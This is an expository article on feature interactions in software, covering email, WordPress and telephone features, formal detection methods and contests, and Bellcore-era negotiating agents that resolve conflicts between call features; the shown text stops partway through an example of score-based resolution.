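# Feature interaction among cooperating software agents

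## What a feature interaction is

A feature interaction is a change in the behavior of a piece of software, or of a whole system, caused by the presence of another piece. Different people usually write the pieces at different times, and each piece may work correctly on its own. Telephone companies encountered the problem first. *About Feature Interaction*, a page on the website of Pamela Zave, who studied the problem at AT&T's research laboratories, dates its recognition in telephony to the early 1980s. It has since appeared in email, cars and home automation, and recently among programs that let a large language model choose their next step.

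Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, gives an example involving two email programs. Bob wants to correspond with Alice anonymously, so Alice has only the address anon@remailer. A remailer program forwards mail sent there to Bob's real address, Bob@host2, and leaves Alice's address in place as the sender's. Bob goes on holiday and turns on an automatic reply. When Alice next writes to him, the auto-reply program answers her directly from Bob@host2, bypassing the remailer. The reply reveals Bob's identity to Alice, even though both programs worked as designed.

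Zave defines a *feature* as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose. The remailer and the auto-reply are both features. They are added to a *base system*, here plain mail delivery, which carries a message to the address on it. *Composition* is the way the base system and features are combined into one running system. Zave writes it as B + F1 + F2, where the plus sign stands for whatever operation combines them.

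That operation includes any rule about which part acts first, and the order can matter a lot. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of two add-ons for the blogging software WordPress. One looks in a post for the tag `[:weather:]`, while the other replaces the characters `:]` with a smiling face. If the smiley add-on runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag, and readers see `[:weather` followed by a smiling face. Running the weather add-on first fixes this.

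The auto-reply is also an *agent*, in the basic sense that it repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. Fisler and Roberts (2004) give code for an auto-reply in *A Case Study in Using ACL2 for Feature-Oriented Verification*. For each incoming message, the program checks whether the sender is on a list of people already answered. If not, it mails the stock reply and adds the sender to the list. A *language-model agent* is an agent in the same sense, but a large language model that can call tools chooses its next action.

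Alice's discovery of Bob's identity is a *system-level outcome*, which means that it belongs to the combined system and appears in no single part's specification (the statement of what that part should do). Kästner and colleagues equate such interactions with what systems engineers call emergent behaviour. "Emergent" here means only that the behaviour is absent from every part's specification. Emergent behaviour can still have a complete explanation, as Bob's exposure does. Kästner and colleagues also point out that anyone who knew of both WordPress add-ons and thought about it could have foreseen the clash between them. But there are too many add-ons for anyone to think about every combination.

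### A formal test

Au and Atlee (1997) give the plainest definition in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*. Features f and g interact if f behaves differently when g is present than when g is absent. Taken literally, this misses Bob's case, where combining the auto-reply and the remailer changes whether Bob stays anonymous but not how either feature behaves. The auto-reply sends the same answer to the same sender whether or not a remailer exists, and the remailer forwards the same mail whether or not Bob is on holiday.

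A test that does catch it appears in Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003), in *Feature interaction*, a survey of the telephone research. Let F1 and F2 be features, and let P1 and P2 be properties that they should guarantee. There is an interaction if

F1 ⊨ P1 and F2 ⊨ P2, but F1 ⊕ F2 ⊭ P1 ∧ P2

where ⊨ means "satisfies", ⊭ means "does not satisfy", ⊕ is composition and ∧ is "and". In words: each feature keeps its own promise when it runs on the base system alone, and the two together break at least one of the promises.

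For the emails, let F1 be the remailer and P1 the property that no message reaching Alice carries Bob's own address. P1 holds as long as Bob answers her by hand through the remailer. Let F2 be the auto-reply and P2 the property that everyone who writes to Bob while he is away gets an answer. The auto-reply satisfies P2 when it runs alone on an ordinary mail system. With both features on, P2 still holds because Alice gets her answer, but P1 fails. "P1 and P2" therefore fails, so the two features interact. In *Feature Modularity*, Atlee (2015) states the same test for any number of features.

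Whether a test finds a feature interaction depends on which properties it checks. Suppose the remailer's author had written a weaker P1, that mail for anon@remailer reaches Bob. The combination satisfies that property, so the test would find no interaction even though Alice sees Bob's name. For this reason, Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues argue in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* that it makes little sense to talk about feature interactions without talking about specifications. People assume some very general requirements without writing them down, such as that a program should not crash, but somebody has to state a more specific one like Bob's wish for anonymity.

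Robert J. Hall, also of AT&T, found 27 interactions among ten common email features, using a mixture of human intuition, simulation and formal test coverage. Fisler and Roberts list the features as basic delivery, digital signatures, signature verification, forwarding, anonymous remailing, encryption, decryption, auto-reply, filtering and mail hosting. Hall concluded that repairing the undesirable behaviour would require developers to revise nine of the ten features after combining them.

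In *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email*, Calder and Miller (2003) applied the formal test to five of Hall's features: encryption, decryption, filtering, forwarding and auto-reply. They used *model checking*, in which a program explores the reachable states of a formal model to see whether a stated property can fail. Their model had one mail server and a handful of users. They first confirmed that each feature satisfied its own property when it was the only one switched on, then switched features on in pairs and checked again, which took the computer a night. They list eight interactions, counting separately the cases where one user has both features and the cases where two users have one each.

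The auto-reply is involved in four of the eight interactions. It should ensure, roughly, that anyone who writes to the user for the first time eventually gets an answer. If the user also filters out that sender's mail, the message never arrives and no answer goes out. If instead the sender filters out the user's mail, the answer goes out but the server discards it.

### Why checking each part alone fails

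In ordinary logic, which is monotonic, adding an assumption never invalidates a conclusion. Features are *non-monotonic* because adding one can make a true statement about the system false. For example, "Mail for Bob ends up in Bob's mailbox" is true of plain delivery but becomes false when Bob turns on forwarding. Similarly, the rule that the caller pays no longer holds when freephone numbers are added. This is normal since, as Calder and colleagues observe, a new feature nearly always requires some modification of the original service.

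Jia and Atlee point out in *Run-Time Management of Feature Interactions* (2003) that two features that do not interact may begin to conflict when a third is added. For example, suppose Bob's auto-reply answers only people in his address book, and Alice is not in it. The remailer and the auto-reply then coexist without harm. Now Bob installs an add-on that saves the address of everybody who writes to him. Alice is in the address book by her second message at the latest, so she gets an auto-reply that reveals Bob's identity. Any two of these three features are safe together (without the remailer, Bob's identity is not secret). The example fits Apel and colleagues' formal rule for interactions among n features, which requires that the full set violate the specification and that no smaller subset contain an interaction.

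Three-way interactions that are invisible in every pair do occur, but they are probably uncommon in behaviour that users can observe. Calder and Miller studied only pairs because earlier evidence from telephone features suggested that such interactions are extremely rare. Apel and colleagues found interactions of more than two features in all four large programs they examined, including the Linux kernel and the Apache web server. These were mostly inside the code, and few of those involving many features affected what a user could observe. Non-monotonicity usually arises when a new feature conflicts with a single existing one.

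Developers usually test each feature by itself, which misses either form of interaction. No test of the auto-reply alone will reveal Bob's problem, because the problem arises only in combination with another feature. Developers could write down what each part assumes about its neighbours and check those assumptions when the parts are combined, but Jia and Atlee doubt that this can work, because nobody can foresee which assumptions a part will need in order to be free of interactions. The auto-reply's developer would have had to anticipate remailers, as well as features that had not yet been invented.

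The WordPress add-ons show the same difficulty. If developers specify each add-on to take the blogger's original text as input, the two cannot run one after the other, because the second gets text that the first has already altered. If they specify each add-on to accept text altered in any way, they cannot specify anything definite about what happens to the blogger's post. Kästner and colleagues conclude that developers have to look at specific combinations, which undoes much of the benefit of dividing the work.

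### Wanted and unwanted interactions

Many feature interactions are deliberate, unlike the accidental ones described so far. Zave criticizes most of the literature for assuming that all interactions are bad. Her counterexample is a telephone system with several treatments for a busy line, such as forwarding the call or offering voice mail. Each treatment has an action, a condition that enables it, and a priority. When treatments are composed, only the enabled treatment with the highest priority acts. If treatments B1 and B2 are both enabled and B2 has the higher priority, B1's action does not happen, even though B1's own description specifies it.

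That is an interaction by the formal test, and it is what the designers want. Without the priority rule, whoever added B2 would have to change B1's condition from E1 to "E1 and not E2". The rule lets people add treatments without changing the old ones, but it means that an action is suppressed. In a 2003 talk, *From Architecture to Requirements*, Zave made the more general point that when developers describe a system feature by feature, interaction is an inevitable by-product of that modularity, whether or not anyone wants it.

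A feature interaction can violate a property and still leave the user better off. In one case that Calder and Miller found by model checking, a man filters out a sender's mail, so his auto-reply does not send her a holiday notice. This violates the auto-reply's property, but he presumably does not want her to receive the notice. Model checking can establish that a property fails, but somebody still has to judge whether the failure matters. Features exist to modify other behaviour, so they interact by definition. Au and Atlee therefore split detection into two jobs. Developers must confirm that the interactions they specified occur, and they must find the ones they did not specify.

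Sometimes the judgement depends on facts outside the software. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, temporarily working at Carol's phone, then Alice's calls should reach him there. If instead Bob is on holiday and Alice has borrowed his office, her calls should stop at his phone rather than go on to Carol, his secretary. The forwarding settings are identical in both situations. The judgement can also depend on who is making it. Bob regards the unmasking as a breach of his privacy, whereas Alice may be glad to know whom she has been writing to. Zave lists conflicting goals between communicating parties among the common causes of feature interaction, and better engineering cannot make those goals agree.

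### Detecting, avoiding and resolving

*Detection* establishes that an interaction exists, such as the leak in Bob's mail, but does not resolve it. Calder and Miller detected interactions in a model. Engineers can also use *run-time monitoring*, which means watching for conflicts and acting on them while the system runs.

*Avoidance* means designing the system so that the interaction cannot arise. Zave's 2003 talk proposes rules for doing this with features that change addresses. One principle is that a person should be able to conceal a more private address behind a more public one if he owns both. When a feature replaces the public address with the private one to reach the owner, the sender must not be able to see the private one. Zave worked this out for telephone networks, and *About Feature Interaction* extends the results to email protocols. Under this principle, Bob@host2 stays hidden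 from Alice no matter which program writes to her. However, every feature has to obey the convention, and Zave lists old features that do not comply and networks that nobody can trust among the reasons real systems fall short of it.

A *resolution* is the rule or procedure that decides what happens when two features want incompatible things. In Jia and Atlee's scheme, features propose changes to the *shared state*, meaning anything that several of them read or change, rather than altering it directly. A separate manager program collects the proposals and approves a set without conflicts, favouring features with higher priority. The remailer could register a constraint that no message to Alice may carry Bob's address. If the remailer ranked above the auto-reply, the manager would then refuse the holiday notice. Bob would stay anonymous, but Alice would get no reply and not know why. A human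 secretary would instead have sent the notice from anon@remailer. Jia and Atlee concede that general-purpose strategies do not produce ideal resolutions, and they leave open whether users would tolerate the ones they get.

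## Telephone call features

Telephone companies were the first to encounter feature interactions because they were early in selling many optional features on top of one shared service. Zave writes that features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control the exchanges that connect calls. A company could then offer call forwarding or call waiting by adding a program. Customers chose the features they needed and could turn many on and off. But every feature altered live conversations between people, so almost any two could act on the same call.

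By 2002, telephone exchanges had hundreds of features, and their software was among the largest systems in the world (Bredereke, *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, 2002). Two hundred features make 19,900 pairs that could interact. An ordinary telephone has only twelve buttons, a hook switch and a few tones, which all the features must share.

Then the number of suppliers grew. *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, 1993) discusses the "intelligent network", a standard interface through which companies could add services to existing exchanges. It was meant to bring out new features faster in a market with many competing suppliers, and Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues considered feature interaction a major obstacle to that. Deregulation later opened the networks to outside firms, which did not want to show each other how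 their products worked. *Feature Interactions* (2014), from a Dagstuhl research seminar, describes the problem in retrospect as a crisis for the industry.

### Three interactions, event by event

Suppose Bob subscribes to *call waiting* and *call forwarding when busy*. Call waiting plays him a tone if someone calls while he is talking, and lets him put one caller on hold while he speaks to the other. Call forwarding when busy sends the new caller to another number, such as his secretary's.

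Bob is talking to Alice when Carol dials his number. The exchange finds his line busy, which triggers both call waiting and call forwarding. If the exchange forwards the call, Bob hears no tone and does not know that Carol rang. If it plays the tone, the secretary's phone does not ring. Calder and colleagues point out that neither outcome meets Bob's expectations. Each feature specifies what should happen to a caller who would otherwise hear the busy tone, and each works as described on a line without the other. A priority rule like the one Zave describes for busy lines would resolve the conflict, provided that somebody notices it and finds out which treatment Bob prefers.

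The best-known interaction is between call screening and call forwarding. Alice's line has *originating call screening*, which blocks outgoing calls to numbers on a list, and Carol's number is on the list. Bob forwards his calls to Carol. When Alice dials Bob, the screening feature doesn't find his number on the list and lets the call proceed. Bob's forwarding feature then redirects the call to Carol, so Alice is connected to someone her line was supposed to block.

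Screening checked the number that Alice dialled, and forwarding sent Bob's incoming call where he asked, but the result is not what whoever drew up the screening list expected. If the exchange had refused to forward Alice's call, Bob's expectation would have failed instead. In Bredereke's version, a parent drew up the list, and the teenager gets around it alone by forwarding his own phone to the forbidden number and then calling himself.

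Bredereke shows that having the exchange work out the forwarding before it screens does not solve the problem. For example, a man who has blocked long-distance calls from his phone might stay with a friend in a neighbouring town and forward his calls there. With the order reversed, the exchange would screen the forwarded calls against his list and block all of them. Bredereke traces the problem to the notion of a "called user". Forwarding changes what the term means, but the screening feature still relies on the old meaning.

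In the remaining case, two copies of the same feature obstruct each other. Zave's example is Call ASAP, which connects its subscriber to a busy person as soon as possible. It waits until the other person's phone is idle, then checks that the subscriber's phone is idle too. It then rings the subscriber, rings the other person and joins the two calls. If any step fails, it sets a timer and tries again shortly.

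While Alice is on the phone, she and Bob each activate Call ASAP to reach the other. Once both phones are idle, the two copies of the feature start at about the same time. Each copy rings its own user, then tries the other person's phone, which is busy because the other copy is ringing it. Both copies stop, wait for the same interval, and collide again. Between attempts both phones are idle, so either person could reach the other by dialing directly.

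Alice and Bob both want to talk to each other, so their wishes don't conflict, but neither gets through. Either copy would have succeeded if the other had been off or if the two timers had been far enough apart. This kind of failure is strictly a *livelock*, because the two programs never stop acting, though people often call it a deadlock.

### Causes

Zave lists eight common causes of feature interaction, and the table pairs each with a short example. Most of the examples are hers, but she gives them separately from the causes, so the pairing is a matter of interpretation.

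| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| A feature makes an exception to a more general one | Bob's Quiet Time feature turns away callers whose business is not urgent. He has also set up forwarding for one caller he wants to hear from, but Quiet Time acts first and disconnects her. |
| People who communicate have conflicting goals | Alice hides her number when she makes calls. Bob subscribes to a feature that displays callers' numbers. |
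| One condition has several possible treatments | Call waiting and forwarding both deal with a busy line. |
| One feature fills a role to which another refers | A sales line picks Bob as the representative on duty. His mobile is off, so his personal voice mail answers a customer who would have been happy with any representative. |
| A protocol for two parties has to serve more | Carol adds Alice to her call with Bob. Some component discards the ringing tone as an error, because a conversation is already in progress, and Carol concludes that the feature is broken. |
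| Assumptions about technology go out of date | Call waiting interrupts every channel of the person on hold. That made sense for voice, but on a videophone it stops the picture too. |
| Features compete for a shared resource | Call waiting and three-way calling both need a "bridge" to handle a second call, and the exchange provides one per line. |
| One signal has several meanings | A traveller pays for a call by credit card and rings her voice mail. She presses "#" as a voice-mail command, and the card feature ends the call. |

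The bridge and hidden-number examples come from Au and Atlee. An interaction can have more than one cause. The callback failure, for example, results partly from competition for two telephones and partly from timing.

Engineers can sometimes work around an overloaded signal. Bredereke once had a calling card that required him to hold "#" down for two seconds, to distinguish this from an ordinary press. But there are not enough such tricks for hundreds of features. Internet telephony relieves this problem, because a computer can send as many different signals as its designers like. Zave thinks it relieves none of the other seven problems, and that the greater number of independent suppliers can cause new ones.

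### The Bellcore benchmark

Cameron and colleagues at Bellcore, the research company that the American regional telephone companies shared, published a collection of example interactions as a benchmark, so that researchers could evaluate and compare their methods on the same cases. The benchmark has 22 numbered examples, which Au and Atlee count as 23 interactions because one example has two parts.

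Cameron and colleagues classified the examples by complexity and by cause. Complexity depends on whether an interaction involves one user or several, and one network component or several. The clash between call waiting and three-way calling needs only one user and one component, while the interaction between Alice's screening and Bob's forwarding involves several of each. The causes fall into three broad classes: one feature violates another's assumptions, the network gives too little support, or the difficulty is common to all distributed systems.

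Au and Atlee used the benchmark to evaluate their tool. Their method represents each feature as a *state machine*, a list of the conditions a call can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The tool combines the machines and tests every combined state for signs of an interaction. It detected 11 of the 23 interactions. It missed the screening case because finding it required a check on logical assertions that they had not yet programmed. They expected this check to bring the total to 15.

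The tool could not detect seven more interactions because they involved things the notation could not describe, such as billing or voice mail. The last missed interaction resembled the Call ASAP failure. Alice has asked the exchange to ring her when Bob's line becomes free, but as soon as he hangs up, Bob uses a different feature to call back his last caller, Alice. Each attempt finds the other person's line busy. Au and Atlee had modelled both features but not how long anything takes, so the tool could not detect a race between them. They were still pleasantly surprised by the overall score, since they had designed the method only for features inside the exchange.

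### Three formal approaches

A formal method describes features in logic or mathematics precisely enough for a computer to analyse the description. Calder and colleagues sort the formal work on telephone features into three approaches, according to what an engineer writes down.

In the *properties only* approach, the engineer states what each feature should achieve and a program looks for contradictions. For example, call waiting might require that a call to Bob's busy line stays there and Bob hears a tone, while forwarding when busy might require that the same call goes to his secretary. These statements contradict each other once the engineer adds that one call cannot be in two places. The approach suits an early stage of design because the engineer doesn't have to describe how either feature works internally.

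The *behaviour only* approach uses a working description of each feature, usually a state machine, and no statement of the feature's purpose. A program combines the descriptions and searches for general signs of trouble, such as a point where nothing can happen next, or a state that the features can no longer reach. If Alice forwards her calls to Bob and Bob forwards his to Alice, a call to either circulates for ever and never reaches the states in which a phone rings, which is how Au and Atlee's tool detects the loop. Calder and colleagues suggest that the approach may be better at finding interactions nobody predicted, because nobody has to think of the right property beforehand. But when Alice gets through to Carol, the call proceeds normally from start to finish, so there may be no general sign of trouble to find.

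The approach that uses *both properties and behaviour* checks a description of how the features work against their stated purposes, which amounts to the formal test described earlier. Model checking is usually used this way.

A toy model of the screening case illustrates such a check. Alice makes one call and has Carol on her screening list. The call can be idle, at the dial tone or refused, or it can be at one of four stages (checking, allowed, ringing, talking) with either Bob or Carol as the destination, which gives eleven possible states. The property to check is that the call never reaches the state "talking to Carol".

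With screening alone, the model checker starts at "idle" and follows every possible step. From the dial tone, Alice can dial Bob or Carol. Screening refuses the call to Carol and allows the call to Bob, whose phone rings and who may answer. The checker reaches eight states, none of which is "talking to Carol", so the property holds. Now add Bob's forwarding, which turns a call allowed to Bob into a call allowed to Carol. The checker reaches nine states this time and prints the path to the forbidden one:

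idle → dial tone → checking Bob → allowed to Bob → allowed to Carol → ringing Carol → talking to Carol

This path is the *counterexample*. An engineer reading it can see that the number changes after the check and is not checked again.

A computer can easily handle nine states, but the number multiplies when several calls run at once. Three independent calls have 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combined states, and six have 531,441. Researchers call this growth the *state explosion*. Au and Atlee encountered it with two features. A group of calls with three-way calling would have about 200 transitions (steps from one state to another), and a group with call waiting about 1,000. When Bob had three-way calling and Carol had call waiting, the model had more than 5,000. These features hardly affect each other when they belong to different people, so each can act at almost any point in the other's progress. The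 tool has to follow every possible order, which means the search can be longest when there are the fewest interactions to find.

When Calder and Miller examined telephone features two at a time in *Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties*, the number of states and the number of properties to check both exploded. To reduce the work, they minimised the models and used symmetry, so a result for one arrangement of users carried over to others that differed only in the users' names. They used scripts to run the remaining checks automatically. Even so, Calder and colleagues found that only a few projects had explored a whole model, and that many examined selected behaviour.

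It is also difficult to choose how much detail to include in a feature's description. The program cannot determine what stays the same unless the description states what the feature does not change. Too much detail about how the feature works may lead the program to report interactions that exist only in the description. In both cases the result describes the model, and someone still has to work out what it means for the telephone exchange.

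### Filtering, and rules for joining features

Because detailed analysis is expensive, many researchers first apply a cheap filter that discards harmless combinations. Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, describe each feature in a single line. The line gives the connection that somebody tried to make and the connection that results. It also names the person whose subscription triggers the feature. Write A, B and C for the users and "Treat" for a recorded announcement or tone. Forwarding and screening are then

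forwarding, triggered by B: (A, B) → (A, C)

screening, triggered by A: (A, B) → (A, Treat)

A program tries every way of matching the people in one line to the people in the other. One matching puts C in place of the person A may not call, so screening becomes (A, C) → (A, Treat). Forwarding then produces the same connection that screening would refuse. One of Kolberg and Magill's six rules flags this pattern. Another flags any two features triggered by the same person's subscription on the same original connection, such as Bob's call waiting and forwarding.

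Kolberg and Magill tried the filter on twelve widely used features. The program derived 1,026 arrangements of users from the 66 possible pairs of features. It finished instantly and flagged 95 arrangements. When they studied the results in detail, they found no real interactions among the arrangements the filter had discarded. This matters more than the speed, because nobody will check the discarded arrangements again.

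The filter flags interactions that may be harmless, such as when Alice rings Bob, forwarding takes the call to Carol's busy phone, and Carol's phone later rings Alice back. Alice may be baffled by a call from a stranger, or content if Carol is Bob's secretary. Kolberg and Magill rightly leave that judgement to the detailed stage. A more serious limit is that their lines contain no times and their 66 pairs leave out a feature paired with itself, so the trial gives no evidence about failures like the one between two copies of Call ASAP.

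Other researchers tried to restrict how features can be joined. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave proposed *Distributed Feature Composition* (DFC), which Bredereke describes as a network of pipes and filters. Each feature consists of one or more boxes, and a call passes through a chain of them from one telephone to the other. Every box must follow the same protocol, and a box with nothing to do lets signals through unchanged. Designers can therefore add a feature without rewriting the others, and the order of the boxes largely determines how the features combine.

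Zave's example of an unwelcome message shows why the order of the feature boxes matters. Bob has blocked Alice's calls and also has voice mail. The blocking feature plays Alice a ringing tone although no phone is ringing. If the voice-mail box comes first in the chain, between Alice and the blocking box, it registers an unanswered call and prompts Alice to leave a message. Putting the blocking box first prevents this, because her call never reaches voice mail.

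Calder and colleagues count Distributed Feature Composition (DFC) among the few software-engineering approaches with published trials at industrial scale, and see it as part of a wider effort to restrict designers to safe arrangements of features. For some pairs of features, though, neither order gives everyone what they want, as with the man who forwarded his calls out of town. Designers then have to change what the features mean, for instance by redefining "the called user" for every feature that depends on it.

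### The contests and PathStar

In 1998 the organisers of the field's regular workshop held a contest for detection tools. *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) sets out the rules. Contestants received ten features in February and had until July to report the interactions among them. They then had about two weeks to analyse two more features together with the original ten. Six contestants submitted entries.

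In *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking*, du Bousquet (1999), a member of the winning team, describes its tool, Lutess. Lutess generates random actions by simulated users instead of exploring every state. The actions must be physically possible, so a user cannot, for example, hang up twice without lifting the receiver in between. A second program checks the responses and reports any that break a stated property. The team simulated four telephones and ran about a million test cases on each of 78 configurations, which had one or two features each.

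Du Bousquet's team found 83 interactions. The contest committee judged 14 of them invalid, and the team missed 19 others that the committee had listed as believed to exist. Du Bousquet attributes both kinds of error mainly to the properties the team had written. For example, the Teen Line feature restricts outgoing calls during homework hours. The team inferred that the subscriber should not pay for any calls in those hours, and reported a violation when call forwarding led to a charge, but the committee did not regard this as a requirement. The misses arose partly because the team had never written down what ends a call, thinking it obvious. Hanging up usually does, but with call waiting it can instead be a step in switching between callers.

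The way the team composed the features also affected how many interactions they found. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and both have a display that shows the caller's number. When someone calls Alice, two interactions occur, because her phone displays the number unnecessarily and Bob's phone, which receives the call, does not display it. When the team gave forwarding priority over the display feature, forwarding suppressed the output to Alice's screen, which hid the first interaction. When they merged the outputs of the two features without giving either priority, Lutess found both interactions.

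After the contest, du Bousquet applied a model checker called Lesar to twelve pairs of the same features. Lutess had found twelve interactions among these pairs, and Lesar found six. On four pairs it ran out of memory or time, and cutting the number of users from four to three did not help. Even the simplest pairs had more than 2,000 states and 17,000 transitions. When Lesar did finish, it gave a proof that covered every assignment of features to users, which random testing cannot provide. Du Bousquet still concluded that testing suited the problem better. Her conclusion is fair for her models and a 1990s workstation, but it does not establish a general result about model checking.

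Gerard Holzmann and Margaret Smith used the model checker SPIN to check a significant part of the call-processing software in the PathStar access server, sold by the equipment maker Lucent. *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000) describes their system, FeaVer, which kept a database of each feature's requirements and the latest result for each one. An engineer could start a new check from a web browser, and the model checker ran in the background. If the software violated a requirement, the engineer received either a diagram of the messages leading up to the failure or a step-by-step trace through the source code.

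PathStar shows that model checking could be used on the software of a real product, and that engineers could use it without first studying the mathematics. The traces also showed where in the source code a failure occurred, which addressed the complaint that results apply only to a model. But FeaVer depended on the database of requirements, just as Lutess depended on its properties, and it needed access to the source code, which Lucent had because the product was its own.

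The Second Feature Interaction Contest was held in 2000. Its organisers again wanted a simple comparison of tools, and also hoped to obtain a catalogue of interactions. They encouraged contestants to look for interactions among three features as well as the usual pairs.

### Whether the research had succeeded

Calder and colleagues asked in 2003 whether all this work had made any significant advance. Their first answer was that, on one view, "we have failed thus far". Formal methods looked promising but had not delivered clear progress, and few working networks used the run-time methods. Most case studies were small, with PathStar the exception, and researchers had tested their methods on interactions they already knew about, although the purpose was to find new ones.

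It makes sense to begin with known cases because, as Kolberg and Magill explain, nobody can measure a method's performance without knowing which interactions it should find. But a researcher who already knows that forwarding defeats screening also knows which property to write, and du Bousquet found that writing the properties was the hardest part. A high score on known interactions is therefore weak evidence of how well the same method would do on a new feature. The contests were a better test because the contestants had to work out for themselves what could go wrong. Calder and colleagues note that the tools did find unexpected interactions there.

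Despite their verdict, Calder and colleagues argued that formal work had greatly improved people's understanding of the problem. It established that adding features is non-monotonic, so a method that assumes otherwise will fail. It also forced engineers to state assumptions they had left vague. The contest supports this claim, since the team's 19 misses exposed unstated assumptions about the end of a telephone call. Calder and colleagues suspected that telephone companies were using some of the research, but there was little evidence either way because competition made the companies reluctant to discuss their methods.

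The reply is convincing about understanding but weaker as a defence of the methods, because most of them require somebody to describe every feature in advance. A single company could describe its own products this way. After deregulation, however, rival firms released new services so often that nobody could even list all the services on a network. Calder and colleagues concluded that interactions between different companies' services might be manageable only while the services were running, using methods that don't require detailed knowledge of how each service works internally.

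## Software agents that negotiate between telephone features

A method that works during calls has to resolve conflicts as well as detect them. An engineer who finds a conflict at design time can rewrite one of the features, but once Carol has dialled, the exchange must do something with her call. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (Reiff-Marganiec, 2002) explains why rewriting stopped being an option. Before deregulation, the company that built an exchange usually wrote its features too, and experienced designers could spot the conflicts themselves. Afterwards, an operator had no source code for its rivals' features and, as Kolberg and Magill point out, might not have a specification either. Its own software was often just as hard to change, because it had grown over decades and the documentation was out of date.

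### Proposals and counter-proposals

*A Negotiation Protocol for a Telecommunications Service Provisioning Environment* describes a method that Griffeth and Velthuijsen first published in 1993 and 1994, when they worked at Bellcore and the Dutch company KPN. They observed that a feature is usually only one way of getting what a person wants. For example, someone who pays to see callers' numbers may only want to know who is calling, and a name would work just as well.

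In Griffeth and Velthuijsen's system, each party to a call, including the subscribers, their equipment and the network, has an agent that holds its goals and policies. To start a call, an agent proposes a set of operations, such as connecting two phones. The agent of each affected party must agree or make a counter-proposal. Negotiation covers only what they call *policy features*, which restrict the operations a party will accept, and not new technical abilities such as voice dialling. It also assumes that every network offers the same standard set of operations, which they acknowledged was not yet true.

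The agents search a *goal hierarchy*, a tree with a general goal at the top and more specific ways of achieving it below. Each agent marks some goals as acceptable or unacceptable and leaves the rest unmarked. A mark on a goal applies to every way of achieving it. An unmarked goal may have both acceptable and unacceptable ways of achieving it, so the agent has to look further down the tree.

A Bellcore patent filed in May 1993, *Method for resolving conflicts among distributed entities*, applies this to a caller with an unlisted number. Alice keeps her number secret, and Bob refuses calls that do not identify the caller. Their agents have the following marks, some of which follow from others:

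| Goal | Alice's agent | Bob's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice calls Bob | unmarked | unmarked |
| Plain call: connect the phones | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Identified call: connect and identify Alice | unmarked | acceptable |
| Identified call, giving her number | unacceptable | acceptable |
| Identified call, giving her name | acceptable | acceptable |

The negotiation takes four steps:

1. Alice asks for a call to Bob. Her agent searches down the tree for an acceptable version and proposes a plain call.
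2. Bob's agent finds this unacceptable. It moves up the tree to infer what the proposal was meant to achieve, which is a call from Alice to Bob. It then moves down another branch and proposes an identified call.
3. Alice's agent has no mark on identified calls in general, so it looks at the two versions. It rejects the one that gives her number and proposes the one that gives her name.
4. Bob's agent accepts, and the exchange connects the call and displays Alice's name.

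A simple priority rule would have either revealed the number or blocked the call. The agents found a third outcome without changing anyone's policy. This works only because Bob accepts either a name or a number. If he wanted the number to ring back, he would mark the name-only version unacceptable, and no arrangement would satisfy both people. Griffeth and Velthuijsen left open how an agent might relax its constraints in such a case.

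In the other main example, Carol's line asks every caller for a key code, and Bob has forwarded his calls to it. Alice rings Bob and is asked for a code she may never have been given. Whether she should need it depends on the purpose of the code and of the forwarding. She should not need it if Bob is visiting Carol and Carol uses the code only to keep strangers from bothering her. She should need it if the code protects the line itself, or if Bob wants Carol to handle his calls.

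In Griffeth and Velthuijsen's example negotiation, Carol's policy is that nobody may use her line without the code. Alice's agent proposes a call to Bob, Bob's agent proposes connecting it to Carol's phone, and Carol's agent adds a request for the code. Alice has marked every kind of call as acceptable, so her agent agrees to the plan, even though she may be unable to carry it out.

### Who runs the negotiation

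Griffeth and Velthuijsen distinguish three kinds of negotiation. In *direct* negotiation, the agents exchange proposals among themselves. In *indirect* negotiation, a separate program called the negotiator passes proposals between them and monitors progress. In *arbitrated* negotiation, the agents give all their preferences to a mediator, which alone decides the outcome.

They chose indirect negotiation because a negotiator can stop an endless exchange of proposals and learn from earlier negotiations which solutions tend to work. Arbitration has the same advantages, but it would require subscribers to show a third party their private policies, such as whom they refuse to speak to.

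The negotiation always ends because the tree contains a finite number of goals and the patent's rules forbid an agent to send the same proposal twice. The two copies of Call ASAP that kept ringing each other's users had no such rule. An agent may refuse outright only when every arrangement it would accept has already been proposed, so the agents will find an arrangement that suits everybody if one exists. This rule weakens the protection of privacy, since an agent may have to reveal much of what it would accept before it can refuse. Griffeth and Velthuijsen also recognised that somebody could write an agent to take advantage of the others, and left that problem for later.

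### Blackboards and scores

Buhr and colleagues had their agents communicate through a *blackboard*, a shared data space where any agent can post information and others can read or change it. The Canadian manufacturer Mitel used the technique in MediaPath, a communications server. *Feature interaction resolution using fuzzy rules*, a patent by Gray, Karmouch and colleagues from Mitel and the University of Ottawa, describes how a later version works. One agent posts a record such as "call request, from Alice, to Bob". Another posts a query with some fields left blank, such as "call request, from anyone, to Bob", and receives the records that match. The agents do not need to know which other agents exist.

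Agents register for an event at one of two levels, notification or sole control. An agent that calculates charges needs only to be notified that a call has begun, whereas a call-screening agent needs sole control so that it can refuse the call. The system reports a conflict only if two agents request control of the same event.

Buhr's design settled conflicts by fixed priority. An action that prohibited a call always beat one that forwarded or permitted it, so users could not influence the result. *Policies for Feature Interaction Resolution* (Amer, Karmouch and colleagues, 2000) replaced the fixed order with scores, normally from 0 to 100, for how well each action suits the circumstances. The action with the highest score wins. Doing nothing always scores 0, so an action can never win if a policy lowers its score below 0.

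One example involves call waiting and an answering machine. An incoming local call has an importance of 60, and a long-distance call has an importance of 90. Once a conversation begins, the system multiplies the call's importance by 0.9. If a new call arrives during the conversation, the answering machine's score is the importance of the current conversation, and call waiting's score is the importance of the new call.

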